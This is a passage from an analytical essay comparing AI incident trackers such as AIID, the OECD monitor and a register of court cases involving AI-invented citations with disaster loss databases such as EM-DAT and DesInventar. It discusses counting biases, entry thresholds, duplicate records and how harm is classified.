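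The simplest remedy would be to record the number of people harmed, as EM-DAT does. AIID has no standard field for this number. Its editors tag the types of people harmed, such as "elderly scam victims", but any numbers appear only in the description and the attached reports. Mengesha and colleagues therefore had to use a language model to estimate a range for the number of victims in each entry.

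### Duplicates and composite stories

AIM is more prone to duplicates than AIID. Many stories continue long after its four-day window for grouping articles. A death, for example, may lead to a lawsuit a year later and a settlement the year after. The similarity check should catch some of these stories, but not reliably. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases of chatbot-related self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching AIM entries, which reduced to three individual cases.

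Some of those 77 entries were duplicates, and others were composite stories. A composite story describes a pattern, such as chatbots giving teenagers dangerous advice, and may mention several cases or none. Counting it as one incident inflates the total if the cases already have their own records, but leaves out most of the harm if it is the only record of hundreds of victims. A tracker can therefore overstate the number of distinct events while understating the number of people harmed, and an analyst can't correct both errors with one adjustment.

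Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a tracker with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems right for scams and discriminatory decisions, which the public rarely hears about. The argument is less reliable for fatal crashes involving driverless cars, because nearly every crash makes the news and may be covered for months.

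Adding the trackers together makes the problem worse. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM to study how organisations respond to incidents. They state clearly that they did not remove events that appeared in more than one tracker, so their total should not be quoted as a number of incidents.

### The five biases in AI trackers

The largest break in AIM's series came in November 2024, when the OECD replaced an older classifier with language models. The older classifier, described in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, worked on English-language articles. In tests it found 90% of the incidents, and 89% of the items it flagged were incidents. It scored only 57% on identifying the type of harm, so any breakdown by harm type that relies on its labels is suspect.

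The definition changed too. The old system looked for "unexpected or unintended" events, which could exclude a deepfake scam that worked as the scammer intended. Part of any later rise in recorded misuse might therefore reflect the new definition. The OECD is relabelling its older records with the current method, which should make the labels more consistent but can't recover events that the old classifier missed.

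AIID's rules have changed more gradually. Its *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes "adaptive criteria" and a growing set of rules. For part of the early data, researchers ran Google searches and opened relevant links from the first three pages of results, so an older event had to still be easy to find online to be included. The second version of the editors' guide, published in October 2026, expanded the standard tags for AI agents and coding assistants. Editors don't have to add these tags to old incidents, so a chart based on them could show a rise in agent incidents even if such incidents had not become more common.

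Editors also add events years after they happened. In September 2026 they added the 2024 Zürich attack and the case of a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest was in the news in 2022. When they can't establish when an event happened, they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article, which shifts some harm into later years.

The OECD has tried to correct for growing attention to AI by comparing the number of incidents with the number of all AI-related news events its system detects. Its presentation *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that incidents have risen in number but stayed stable relative to those events. This suggests that much of the rise might come from the growth of AI news in general. It doesn't show that the rate of harm is stable, because the comparison is with news coverage rather than with how much AI is used.

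None of the trackers has a numerical entry threshold like EM-DAT's ten deaths. AIID's editors look for a consequence that matters beyond the malfunction. A corrected court filing or brief damage to someone's reputation may qualify, but a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people does not. This low threshold lets AIID record harm to individuals, which EM-DAT usually can't, but it relies on judgement, and two editors could reasonably disagree about a minor case. In practice, whether an incident enters AIID or AIM often depends on whether a journalist chose to report it.

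The trackers record sudden, shocking harms much better than slow ones. For example, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, classified 447 as sexualisation or sexual exploitation, about a third of the total, and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. The researchers warn against concluding that the first group of harms outweighs the second, because dependence builds up in private.

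Trackers may record a slow harm only when it ends in a sudden one. The study includes a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot character. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life and the long period of attachment as the failure that led to it. The case might well not have been recorded as an incident if he had survived.

The same study shows how much a finding can depend on one tracker. AIM supplied 1,143 of the incidents, AIAAIC 141 and AIID 47. AIM contributed about 24 times as many as AIID, although it holds only about six times as many incidents overall. The study may have dropped some AIID entries as duplicates, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, its results mainly reflect the news that AIM captures.

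AIID's incident count also tends to exclude statistical evidence of harm. Suppose a university study shows that a hiring algorithm rejects women more often than equally qualified men, but identifies no individual applicants. Under AIID's current guide, this is normally an "issue" rather than an incident, so it is not counted. A single applicant's credible complaint about the same algorithm could count as an incident, even though the study might be much stronger evidence of widespread harm.

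The editors seem to have been more flexible in the past. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that AIID chose to index harms to society as incidents even when no individual was clearly harmed, such as YouTube's alleged tendency to recommend videos about election fraud to viewers who already doubted the result. The 2026 guide still allows exceptions, but its default appears stricter, so AIID could record fewer such incidents in future.

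The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's records into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares show what journalists are paying attention to. But they always add up to 100%, so a burst of stories about deepfakes can make privacy harms appear to decline even if reports of them are growing.

Disaster databases have fields for deaths and damage, though they record them unevenly, while AI trackers mostly use labels. AIM's older severity scale had one level for deaths and another for serious injuries, but it grouped financial, psychological and reputational harm with very minor injuries, so a family's loss of its savings to a voice-cloning scam would have had the same severity as a bruise.

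AIM also writes an event's summary and details when it first adds the event, so the record may not change if the known number of victims later rises from three to 300. EM-DAT's annual review can catch such changes, and AIID's editors can attach later reports to an incident.

The MIT tracker's "Negligible" rating is ambiguous in much the same way as a blank in EM-DAT, because it includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type. If an article about a wrongful arrest doesn't mention the victim's mental health, there may have been no lasting effect or the reporter may not have asked, and the rating is the same in both cases. A single incident can also involve several of the 13 categories of harm, so adding the category totals together would count some incidents more than once.

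Sometimes the reports contain too little detail to code. In the child-incident study, researchers could not assign an individual harm to 112 of the 1,331 incidents. When two of them independently coded a sample of 150, their agreement on harm categories was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. By convention, that level supports only tentative conclusions. Paeth and colleagues expect some gaps to remain even under mandatory reporting, because companies may not keep the relevant logs or may lose them.

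The child-incident study can't show whether harm to children is more common in one region than another, because its sources are mostly in English and it doesn't code incidents by country. AIM assigns a country to each event and selects articles partly to balance media from different countries. This helps describe the events AIM detects, but AIM still misses events that no monitored outlet covered.

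AIID depends on what its contributors read. Some use translation tools to find sources in other languages, but 123 people can't follow the local press of every country. Automated coding may add another bias. When Popchanovska and colleagues checked 375 statements that a language model had extracted from articles, 87% were faithful to the source, and the errors were concentrated in articles not written in English. AIM uses a different model, but the result is a good reason for the OECD to publish AIM's accuracy by language.

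### What AI trackers do better than disaster databases

AIID's greatest strength is that it publishes its sources. Anyone can open an incident, read the attached reports and judge whether the editor's summary is fair, which EM-DAT's users can't do. Under the guide, editors should preserve the wording of each source, prefer sources without a paywall, and briefly note why they chose a disputed date. AIID also offers dated copies of the whole database for download.

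Published sources let other researchers classify the same events in their own way. The MIT tracker exists only because AIID's reports are available. Researchers could also apply one fixed set of rules to every stored report, old and new, which would remove the time bias caused by changing labels but not the bias caused by missing events. AIM is less convenient for such work because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, users can't download it in bulk and can export only 100 results at a time.

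AI trackers also include deliberate harm, such as fraud and harassment, and near misses or hazards, which EM-DAT leaves out on purpose. AIID names the alleged developer and deployer when its sources do, so a regulator can look up all the recorded incidents involving one company. The number of incidents recorded for a company still depends on media coverage, and large companies attract more of it. Under the editors' guide, an "implicated" system need not be solely responsible, or even defective.

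### Why companies and governments contribute so little

Sean McGregor, the founder of AIID, began work on it in late 2018. He expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share the data. In a blog post, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) conceded that this had not happened as he had hoped.

Companies know the most about AI failures, but McGregor says legal liability discourages them from writing about these failures. A company that writes a detailed account of how its product hurt someone may have to give that account to the victim's lawyers. This risk grew in March 2026, when a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies do collect complaints and reports of bugs and model flaws, but they avoid calling them incidents or harms.

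McGregor thinks governments face a political obstacle to collecting data on harm. They have long collected data on computer security flaws, and most people accept that sharing it benefits everyone. Data on harm could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, so those companies are likely to resist its collection. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents and broaden the scope later. He also advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase their liability.

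This advice is realistic, but it would do little in the short term to produce comparable statistics. Reports that stay inside a company may make its products safer, but they don't add to a public count. Starting with security incidents would also improve the recording of one type of harm before the others, so a country would record more hacked chatbots while wrongful benefit decisions remained as hard to count as they are now.

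AIID is an archive of public allegations, with no count of victims and no measure of exposure. It is better evidence of what can go wrong, and of how people have described it, than of how often it happens. McGregor also calls AIID the "world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", which is too strong a claim for this kind of record.

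## DesInventar and the counting of small events

EM-DAT's entry rules exclude most small disasters, and AI trackers miss small incidents that nobody writes about. LA RED, a Latin American network of disaster researchers, developed DesInventar in 1994 to count small events. It is a method, with open-source software, for building national disaster loss databases, and it sets no minimum size for an entry.

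Staff in each country compile its inventory from official records or the press, recording losses separately for each municipality or district. *The Economic and Social Effects of Small Disasters* (Marulanda, Cardona and Barbat) gives the destruction of a single house and a frost that ruins five people's crops as examples of events that qualify. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) later helped governments elsewhere adopt the method. By 2019 it had data in DesInventar's format for 104 countries.

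Recording by municipality also changes the unit of count. If a flood killed two people in each of 25 municipalities, EM-DAT would publish one row for it, while a DesInventar inventory could hold 25. An analyst counting disasters must therefore group the local records first, and comparing raw record counts from the two databases exaggerates the difference between them.

### Intensive and extensive losses

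UN reports divide disaster losses into two kinds. *Intensive* losses come from a few large disasters and are concentrated where those disasters strike. *Extensive* losses come from many small and medium-sized disasters scattered across a country, such as flash floods, landslides and fires. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, published by UNISDR (now UNDRR), classes a disaster as intensive if it kills at least 30 people or destroys at least 600 houses. Some extensive losses appear in EM-DAT, since a landslide that kills 15 people is below the UN's threshold of 30 deaths but above EM-DAT's threshold of ten.

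An invented year of disasters shows what a threshold of ten deaths can hide.

| Number of events | Deaths in each | Total deaths | Deaths recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0 |
| **106** | | **300** | **100** |

The threshold keeps six events and 100 deaths, so it loses 94% of the events and two-thirds of the deaths. (EM-DAT's other criteria would let some of the small events back in, for instance those that affected at least 100 people.)

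The threshold can also distort the trend. Suppose better warnings prevent the largest disaster next year, while the number of two-death events rises from 100 to 125. The true toll is again 300, but recorded deaths fall from 100 to 50, so the government appears to have halved its disaster deaths.

### What small disasters cost Colombia

EM-DAT recorded 97 disasters in Colombia between 1971 and 2002, while DesInventar recorded more than 19,000 events. Marulanda et al. (2010) used the DesInventar records to estimate what small disasters had cost the country, and their companion paper gives fuller tables.

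They first removed the records with extreme losses, using cut-offs they describe as arbitrary. They then added up the damage in the remaining records and priced housing and farming separately. For housing, they counted four damaged houses as one destroyed house and multiplied the total by the cost of building a basic social housing unit, excluding land. For farming, they multiplied the hectares of damaged crops by the average cost of a typical hectare in flooded areas. The results work out at roughly $3,900 per house and $490 per hectare.

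| | Small disasters, 1971–2002 | Nevado del Ruiz eruption, 1985 | Quindío earthquake, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 9,475 | 24,442 | 1,862 |
| People affected | 1,745,531 | 232,546 | 160,336 |
| Houses destroyed | 93,160 | 5,402 | 35,949 |
| Estimated loss | $1.65 billion | $0.25 billion | $1.59 billion |

Small disasters therefore cost slightly more than the earthquake and 6.7 times as much as the eruption, although they killed far fewer people than the eruption. The second ratio is probably too high, because it isn't adjusted for inflation and 58% of the small losses date from the 1990s. Crops account for 65% of the total, and Marulanda and colleagues concede that the crop figures may be overestimates. But they left out roads, bridges, factories and shops.

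They also classified each record by the size of its losses, whatever the cause. Moderate damage in a municipality on the edge of a large earthquake could therefore count as a small disaster, so some of the $1.65 billion may come from disasters that EM-DAT also recorded. The 1.7 million people affected include some counted more than once, because the same poor communities were hit repeatedly.

Adjusted for inflation, 32 years of losses came to only 2.25% of Colombia's 2002 GDP. The researchers accept that such losses hardly matter in macroeconomic terms, but they are concerned that the losses fall on poor households, most of which get no help to recover and may lose their livelihoods again a few years later.

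The evidence for a trend is weaker. Estimated losses grew 2.6-fold between the 1980s and the 1990s, while the number of events grew by about 31%. Marulanda and colleagues assume that the data have been equally good since the 1970s, and conclude that hazards, or people's exposure and vulnerability to them, must have increased. But recorded damage to houses rose tenfold between those decades, while deaths fell by more than a third. Better recording of minor damage could explain part of that pattern, and so could damage to houses on the edges of the 1999 earthquake.

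### Results from other countries

Later UN work suggests that Colombia is not unusual. UNISDR combined the national inventories of 85 countries and states and found that extensive disasters accounted for 99.1% of local loss reports and more than 45% of economic losses, but only 14% of deaths. Most of the recorded deaths therefore occurred in larger events, unlike in the invented example above. For disasters, a threshold leaves out a much larger share of the economic losses than of the deaths.

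EM-DAT reported $157 billion in economic losses worldwide for 2012. UNISDR estimated that the true figure would be about 60% higher, or $250 billion, if extensive losses in the rest of the world resembled those in 82 countries with inventories. That is a large extrapolation, but reinsurers and brokers made their own estimates, which were also higher than EM-DAT's, from $160 billion at Munich Re to $200 billion at Aon.

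National reports also record more deaths than EM-DAT. UNDRR's *Progress in achieving the global targets of the Sendai Framework* (2019) compared the two in 83 countries for 2005–2015 and found the national figures 39% higher on average. UNDRR attributes the gap to different methods, particularly EM-DAT's thresholds. Thresholds probably don't explain all of it. If extensive disasters cause 14% of deaths, adding them all to a database that had none would raise its total by only 16%. The average may also give a lot of weight to quiet years, when small disasters cause a larger share of deaths. In 2008, by contrast, one cyclone in Myanmar accounted for 97% of deaths in EM-DAT and 85% in the national data.

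### The price of having no threshold

Almost any country will record a disaster that kills 500 people, but a landslide that destroys one house is recorded only if someone in the district files a report or a local newspaper covers it, and someone in the capital then enters it. Counting small events adds to the recorded harm, but the chance that they are recorded varies much more from place to place than it does for large disasters.

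*Disaster Data’s Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, an essay by the disaster researcher Matheus de Souza published by In Development, gives the example of Peru, whose inventory relies on a single source that covers events near Lima far better than those in remote areas. A map of Peru's small disasters therefore partly reflects that source's coverage. De Souza adds that countries have few incentives to maintain their inventories, which requires paying every year to train staff and check data. Governments may also have reasons to adjust the figures, since the number they report as "affected" can help to decide whether they qualify for climate finance, and they define that term in different ways.

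Uneven recording can also distort trends. UNISDR reported in 2015 that deaths in extensive disasters had risen almost fourfold since 1990 in countries with consistent data. In 2019, UNDRR shortened the period it analysed because the inventories had less data for the early years, which might have biased its previous results. Some of the rise may therefore come from better recording, much like the growth in small events that Our World in Data found in EM-DAT.

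Even so, recording small events is better than excluding them, provided that each record includes the size of the loss. An analyst can then ignore everything below ten deaths when comparing countries, and use the full inventory to decide where one country should build drains. EM-DAT's users can't recover the small events it leaves out. AIID accepts incidents with a single victim but has no victim count, so an analyst can't filter its incidents by that measure.

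### DELTA Resilience

UNDRR is replacing DesInventar with DELTA Resilience, which it is developing with the UN Development Programme and the World Meteorological Organization. UNDRR's *Disaster losses and damages tracking* describes the new system as combining software with data standards, methods and training. Like DesInventar, it has no minimum threshold, and it covers both slow-onset and sudden events.

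The main change is that the system records hazards and losses separately and links them. A weather service can enter a storm with its own identifier, and the disaster agency can then link deaths and damage to it. If the storm sets off a landslide, users can record that connection as well. This should make it easier to study why two similar storms did very different amounts of damage, which users can't learn from a list of losses alone. Users can also break down deaths and injuries by combinations of age, sex and disability, for example to find the number of older women with disabilities who died.

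The rollout is at a fairly early stage. UNDRR released a trial version of the software in June 2025. That October, delegates from 18 Arab states tried out the system and drafted national plans at a workshop in Doha, according to UNDRR's *Arab States accelerate disaster loss and damage data* (2025). By October 2026, implementation was under way in 35 countries and in preparation in 11 more, and another 27 were "engaged". By comparison with these 73 countries, 104 had data in the old format in 2019, though the two groups may not fully overlap. A country can also take part by improving its existing database, so some of the 35 may not be using the new software.

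A conversion tool transfers old DesInventar records into the new system and updates their categories. It can't add events that local officials never wrote down, so the gaps in the records from outside Lima would remain.

### Invented citations in court filings

Invented citations in court filings are a good test of whether these lessons carry over to AI harms. A lawyer, or someone without a lawyer, asks a chatbot for legal authorities and files a document citing decisions that don't exist. There are now a great many such cases, though each usually does modest harm: the other side and the judge waste time, the client's case may suffer, and the lawyer may be fined.

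Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a register called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Charlotin also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The register doesn't attempt to cover false citations that no court noticed.

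In May 2025 the register of AI hallucination cases had 87 cases from nine countries, according to *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A year later it had 1,455. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the register and found 2,184 cases from dozens of countries by 10 October 2026. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, or 68%.

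AIID includes some of the same cases. Its incident 541 is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023, and it has 58 reports attached. Incident 615, a similar case in Colorado a few weeks later, has four. Nobody appears to have published a total for such cases in AIID, but it cannot exceed the number of incidents in the whole database. Charlotin's register, which covers only this kind of case, had almost as many cases in May as AIID had incidents of every kind in mid-2026, and by October it had several hundred more.

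The gap is partly due to grouping. One record in the OECD monitor, *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025), covers unrelated cases involving lawyers in California, New Jersey and elsewhere. News value also contributes to the gap. The first case of its kind attracted reporters from around the world, but the two-thousandth is unlikely to receive 58 articles.

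A specialised register can also record details that suit its subject. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabricated decisions, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation, along with the fine. An analyst can therefore distinguish a brief with one bad citation from one with eighteen. With a standard estimate of the hours each false citation wastes, they could estimate the harm in money, much as Marulanda and colleagues did for damaged houses.

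### How complete is the register?

The commercial legal databases Lexis and Westlaw attach warnings to decisions that discuss invented citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted these warnings in early June 2026 and compared them with Charlotin's American cases.

| Source | Federal courts | State courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
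| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three sources give similar figures for federal courts, with the highest about 12% above the lowest, but for state courts the highest is more than double the lowest. Their definitions differ somewhat, so some mismatch is expected, but uneven access to decisions is a likely reason for the larger gap. The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out that many rulings by state trial courts never reach a searchable database. Even an inventory without a threshold therefore covers American state courts poorly, as it does the Peruvian districts far from Lima.

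The warnings are an unstable measure. The librarian who made the comparison had set up an automatic search for Westlaw's notice, which stopped finding cases when Westlaw changed the wording. Lexis was introducing a new notice that users could not yet search for. Anyone who relied on either search might have concluded that the problem had suddenly stopped.

All three counts also leave out filings that nobody caught. A false citation enters Charlotin's register only if an opponent or a judge notices it, the judge writes about it, the court publishes the decision, and Charlotin finds it. Courts in different countries surely differ at each of these stages, and in how many lawsuits they handle, so the American share doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless. The register's growth doesn't measure the growth of the problem either, because Charlotin also adds older decisions. Sorting cases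 by year of decision is better. Vaquill AI did this for American entries involving lawyers and found 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. The rise is steep, but judges have also become more alert to the problem.

The register often doesn't record which product was responsible. Of 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 117 name an AI tool. For most of the rest, the court inferred that AI was involved or never identified the tool. The data can therefore support claims about invented citations in general, but not a ranking of chatbots.

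Unlike most AI harms, invented citations can be checked by outsiders without the AI company's logs, because anyone can look up whether a cited decision exists. Researchers could take a random sample of court filings, check every citation, and estimate how many false ones courts miss, but this would take a lot of work. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI could do the checking, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which they had inserted errors. GPT-5, the best of five models, found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources, but scored only 55% on a measure that also penalises false alarms. These figures imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong, so people would still have to check each one. Newer models may well do better, although Liu and colleagues found that restricted access to commercial legal databases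 was also a limit.

### Registers as the AI counterpart of local inventories

Charlotin's register works much like a DesInventar disaster inventory. Someone who knows the sources records small events one by one, and so finds far more of them than a general catalogue can. *AI Hacking Incidents*, which tracks AI-assisted cyberattacks, is another example.

AI registers cannot be added together as readily as national disaster inventories. Each national inventory covers many hazards within one country, and UNISDR reported that 95% of them followed a comparable method, which allowed it to pool 85. Most AI registers cover one type of harm, and their keepers set their own rules. The barrister Matthew Lee, for example, maintains a British list of false-citation cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reported the list's hundredth entry in October, but the list includes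 suspected and disputed cases, and an entry is not always a separate judgment. Charlotin's register also covers Britain. Adding Lee's 100 entries to Charlotin's 2,184 would count some cases twice and mix two definitions.

A more serious limit is that false citations are unusually easy to register, because courts record what happened, with names and dates, and publish much of it. No institution routinely does this when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or a hiring system rejects someone unfairly, and even a perfect register would miss harms too diffuse to form separate events. If people set up registers only where documents already exist, the best-documented harms will seem the most common. Specialised registers would then cover some types of harm better than others, as DesInventar covers some districts better than others.

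The registers kept by Charlotin and Lee are also fragile, because each is run alongside other work and could end if its keeper changed jobs. A national inventory at least has a government that can be asked to maintain it, even if many governments do so badly. A general tracker such as AIID could reduce that risk by regularly saving copies of the registers and their inclusion rules, without adding their cases to its own incident count.

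## Hazard Information Profiles and the classification of AI harms

Specialised registers and general AI trackers each use their own categories, so combining them requires mapping one set to another. Disaster agencies had the same problem until fairly recently. In 2019, UNDRR and the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, set up a working group to list the hazards relevant to the Sendai Framework, a 2015 UN agreement on reducing disaster risk. The group produced the Hazard Information Profiles, which number, name and define each hazard. The first edition had 302 hazards, and the current one has 281. The *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (UNDRR and International Science Council, 2025) describes the revision, which involved 330 authors and reviewers.

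### What the list contains

UNDRR's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) sorts the hazards into eight types.

| Type | Hazards | Example | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorological and hydrological | 53 | Heatwave | MH0501 |
| Extraterrestrial | 10 | Meteorite impact | ET0203 |
| Geological | 25 | Earthquake | GH0101 |
| Environmental | 24 | Wildfires | EN0205 |
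| Chemical | 27 | Lead | CH0103 |
| Biological | 83 | Cholera | BI0204 |
| Technological | 50 | Malware | TL0101 |
| Societal | 9 | Civil unrest | SO0103 |

In the identifier MH0501, MH is the hazard type, 05 is the cluster of temperature-related hazards, and 01 is heatwave. The first edition numbered the hazards of each type in one sequence. The new system leaves room in every cluster, so a later edition can add a new kind of flood beside the others without renumbering existing hazards.

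Each profile has a definition, common synonyms, a unit of measurement if one exists, and examples of causes and effects. Since 2025, each has also included a diagram of the hazards that can trigger the profiled hazard and those it can trigger. For example, a tropical storm can set off a mud flow and flood the sewers, and the flooding may then lead to cholera. The diagrams show only some of the possible triggers and leave out looser links, such as drought making wildfires more likely.

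To keep the list to a manageable length, the working group admitted a hazard only if it could affect a community, its extent in space and time could be measured, and people could act before and after it struck. The group left out underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change.

A shared hazard list helps countries count the same kinds of event, but it doesn't provide the exposure figures needed to calculate a harm rate. UNDRR and the International Science Council acknowledge that nobody has done comparable work on exposure or vulnerability.

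### How a concordance table keeps old records usable

A revision can break a long series of records, because the same event may have a different code, or none, in the new edition. The 2025 revision therefore came with a *concordance table*, which maps the old edition's categories to the new ones. How well the table works depends on the type of change.

| Change | First edition | 2025 edition | Effect on an old record |
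|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbered | Heatwave, MH0047 | MH0501 | Software can replace the code |
| Merged | Four tsunami codes, three of them by trigger | MH0705 | Software can replace the code, but it no longer shows the trigger |
| Split | Polluted air, MH0018 | EN0102 (point source) or EN0103 (outdoor air) | Somebody has to reread the record |
| Removed | Lightning triggered by a volcano, GH0018 | None | The record has no new code |
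| Added | None | Marine heatwave, MH0708 | Earlier events may be under other codes or missing |

Merging codes can also move losses from one type to another. Three of the four old tsunami codes were geological, but the new one is meteorological and hydrological. An analyst who compared totals by type across the two editions might wrongly conclude that geological disasters had become less deadly. Converting the whole series to the new codes first would prevent this.

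Conversion tables can contain errors too. The draft table of May 2025, marked as awaiting corrections, lists mpox under BI0204, the code for cholera. The online list has the correct code, BI0224. Software that used the draft to convert old records would have relabelled mpox outbreaks as cholera.

The table is least helpful for cyber hazards. Of the ten old cyber codes, three continue under new numbers, and a fourth, on breaches of personal information, is split between two new entries. The table marks the other six only as "Reorganized" and gives no successors, so analysts have to guess where old records under those codes belong. A record of an "outage", for example, might belong under denial of service, which the new edition defines broadly.

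EM-DAT used a different method when it simplified its categories in September 2023. EM-DAT's *Disaster Classification System* explains that users can download a copy of the database from before the change and match it to the current version by disaster number. This shows how each record's category changed, even where one category was split into several and a table of categories could not show which new category each record went to. An AI tracker could do the same by giving every incident a permanent number and keeping the old labels when it adopts new ones.

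### Main and associated types

Many disasters involve several hazards, so a database needs a rule for which one to count. EM-DAT lists each disaster under one main type, usually the hazard that set it off, and may add *associated types* for hazards that followed or occurred at the same time. Under this rule, CRED reclassified most famines as droughts but kept "famine" as an associated type, because it adds information that "drought" does not.

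A disaster has the same main type in every country it affects, but its associated types can differ. A flood might cause landslides in one country but not in its neighbour. About 15% of entries have an associated type, and only 3.5% have two or more. Floods with landslides are the most common combination.

When one hazard triggers another, EM-DAT records all the losses under a single main type. If a flood and the landslides it triggers kill 40 people, all 40 deaths appear under floods, even if the landslides killed 30 of them. A table of deaths by main type could therefore understate the danger from landslides.

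Disasters with more than one hazard also account for a disproportionate share of economic losses. *Reclassifying historical disasters*, a study of EM-DAT records for 1900–2023, classed about 19% of 16,535 disasters as multi-hazard and attributed nearly 59% of economic losses to them. Single-hazard disasters killed more people. Some of the difference in losses may come from reporting, since costly disasters get more detailed accounts, which are more likely to mention a second hazard.

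AI incidents often involve chains of events too. Suppose criminals steal a bank's customer records and use them to make convincing scam calls with an AI voice. Under EM-DAT's rule, the main type would be the data breach, because it came first. A police force would probably call the same case fraud. Either choice is defensible, but two countries that choose differently will report different numbers of frauds.

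### Where AI fits among the existing hazards

None of the 50 technological or nine societal hazards has AI in its name. The seven entries in the cyber cluster are malware, data breaches, advanced persistent threats (skilled and well-funded attackers), denial of service, supply chain attacks, cyberbullying and social engineering, which includes phishing. The societal list covers armed conflict and its aftermath, civil unrest, violence, crowd crushes, suicide clusters and financial shocks.

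Some AI incidents fit these entries well. A fatal crash involving a driverless car is a road traffic accident. Sexual deepfakes of a former neighbour could count as cyberbullying, which UNDRR's *Cyber Hazards* (2025) defines as including deliberately sharing false or harmful content about someone.

Other incidents have no obvious place on the list. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved no malware, breach or attack. The entry for suicide clusters does not fit a chatbot that contributes to one person's suicide, and no entry covers discriminatory hiring. The first edition's entry for misconfigured software and hardware was perhaps the closest match for a faulty model, but it is one of the six cyber codes without a successor.

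EM-DAT is even less suitable. Its technological branch covers industrial, transport and miscellaneous accidents and has no cyber category. According to EM-DAT's *Classification Glossary*, the definitions in this branch are the project's own older ones and don't follow an international standard. CRED is working on making EM-DAT's categories compatible with the UN list, but that would not by itself bring deliberate attacks within the database's scope.

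### Should AI be a hazard or a cause?

Adding AI to the list as a hazard would be one way to fill the gap. Each profile names a coordinating agency where there is one, so an AI entry might make an institution responsible for the subject. There is also a precedent for naming a particular source of danger. The chemical team added a profile for ammonium nitrate because of the number and scale of past explosions, although "explosion" was already on the technological list.

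That precedent also shows the drawback, because an ammonium nitrate explosion now fits two entries, and whoever records it in a database that allows only one main type has to choose between them. The same would happen with AI. Suppose a country has 1,000 fatal road crashes in each of two years, and automated driving systems are involved in 20 the first year and 100 the second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
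|---|---|---|
| Road traffic accidents, if AI is a separate hazard | 980 | 900 |
| Road traffic accidents, if AI is recorded as a cause | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes involving AI, under either method | 20 | 100 |

If deaths involving automated driving are classified under a separate AI hazard, road deaths appear to be falling even though the roads are no safer. Recording AI as a cause of road deaths instead keeps the road death figures comparable over time and still shows the growing involvement of automated driving.

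The working group's rules also support treating AI as a cause of hazards. AI in general has no specific time and place, unlike a particular scam or crash. The same is true of climate change, which the group classed as a driver of risk and left off its list, even though it contributes to listed hazards. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security similarly describes AI as making social engineering more effective through realistic phishing messages and deepfake impersonation.

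Treating AI as a cause works only if the database has a field for causes. Without one, AI-related harms could not be separated from the totals for fraud and road accidents. This approach also does not help with harms such as wrongful benefit decisions, which have no suitable hazard entry. It would be better to add entries for those that describe the event, such as "wrongful automated decision", whatever technology was involved. The open numbering system makes entries easy to add, and UNDRR and the International Science Council have recommended that future reviews look for emerging hazards.

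### What the AI schemes classify

AI researchers have developed several schemes of their own. Sidhu and colleagues divide the main ones into those that classify why an incident happened and those that classify the harm it did.

The AI Harm Framework, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. Its categories include physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights. The MIT tracker's severity ratings use ten categories based on this framework and add three more: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

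Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), also from 2023, mainly covers technical causes. A coder records the system's purpose (such as face recognition), the technology it used (such as a transformer neural network), and what went wrong (such as bias in the distribution of its data). The coder also marks each label as "known" or "potential", which is useful because news reports seldom explain how a system failed.

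MIT designed two taxonomies for risks and later applied them to incidents. The *causal taxonomy* records which entity caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. The *domain taxonomy* sorts cases by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

A hypothetical fraud shows how these schemes differ. A criminal copies a woman's voice from an online video, calls her father in that voice, and persuades him to send $15,000 for bail.

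| Scheme | What it classifies | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard Information Profiles | Hazard | Social engineering, TL0107 |
| CSET | Harm | Tangible harm that has occurred: financial loss |
| GMF | Goal, method and technical failure | Goal: imitating speech. Method: neural network (potential). Failure: none known |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity, intention and timing | A human, intentionally, after the system's release |
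| MIT domain taxonomy | Subject area | Probably malicious use |

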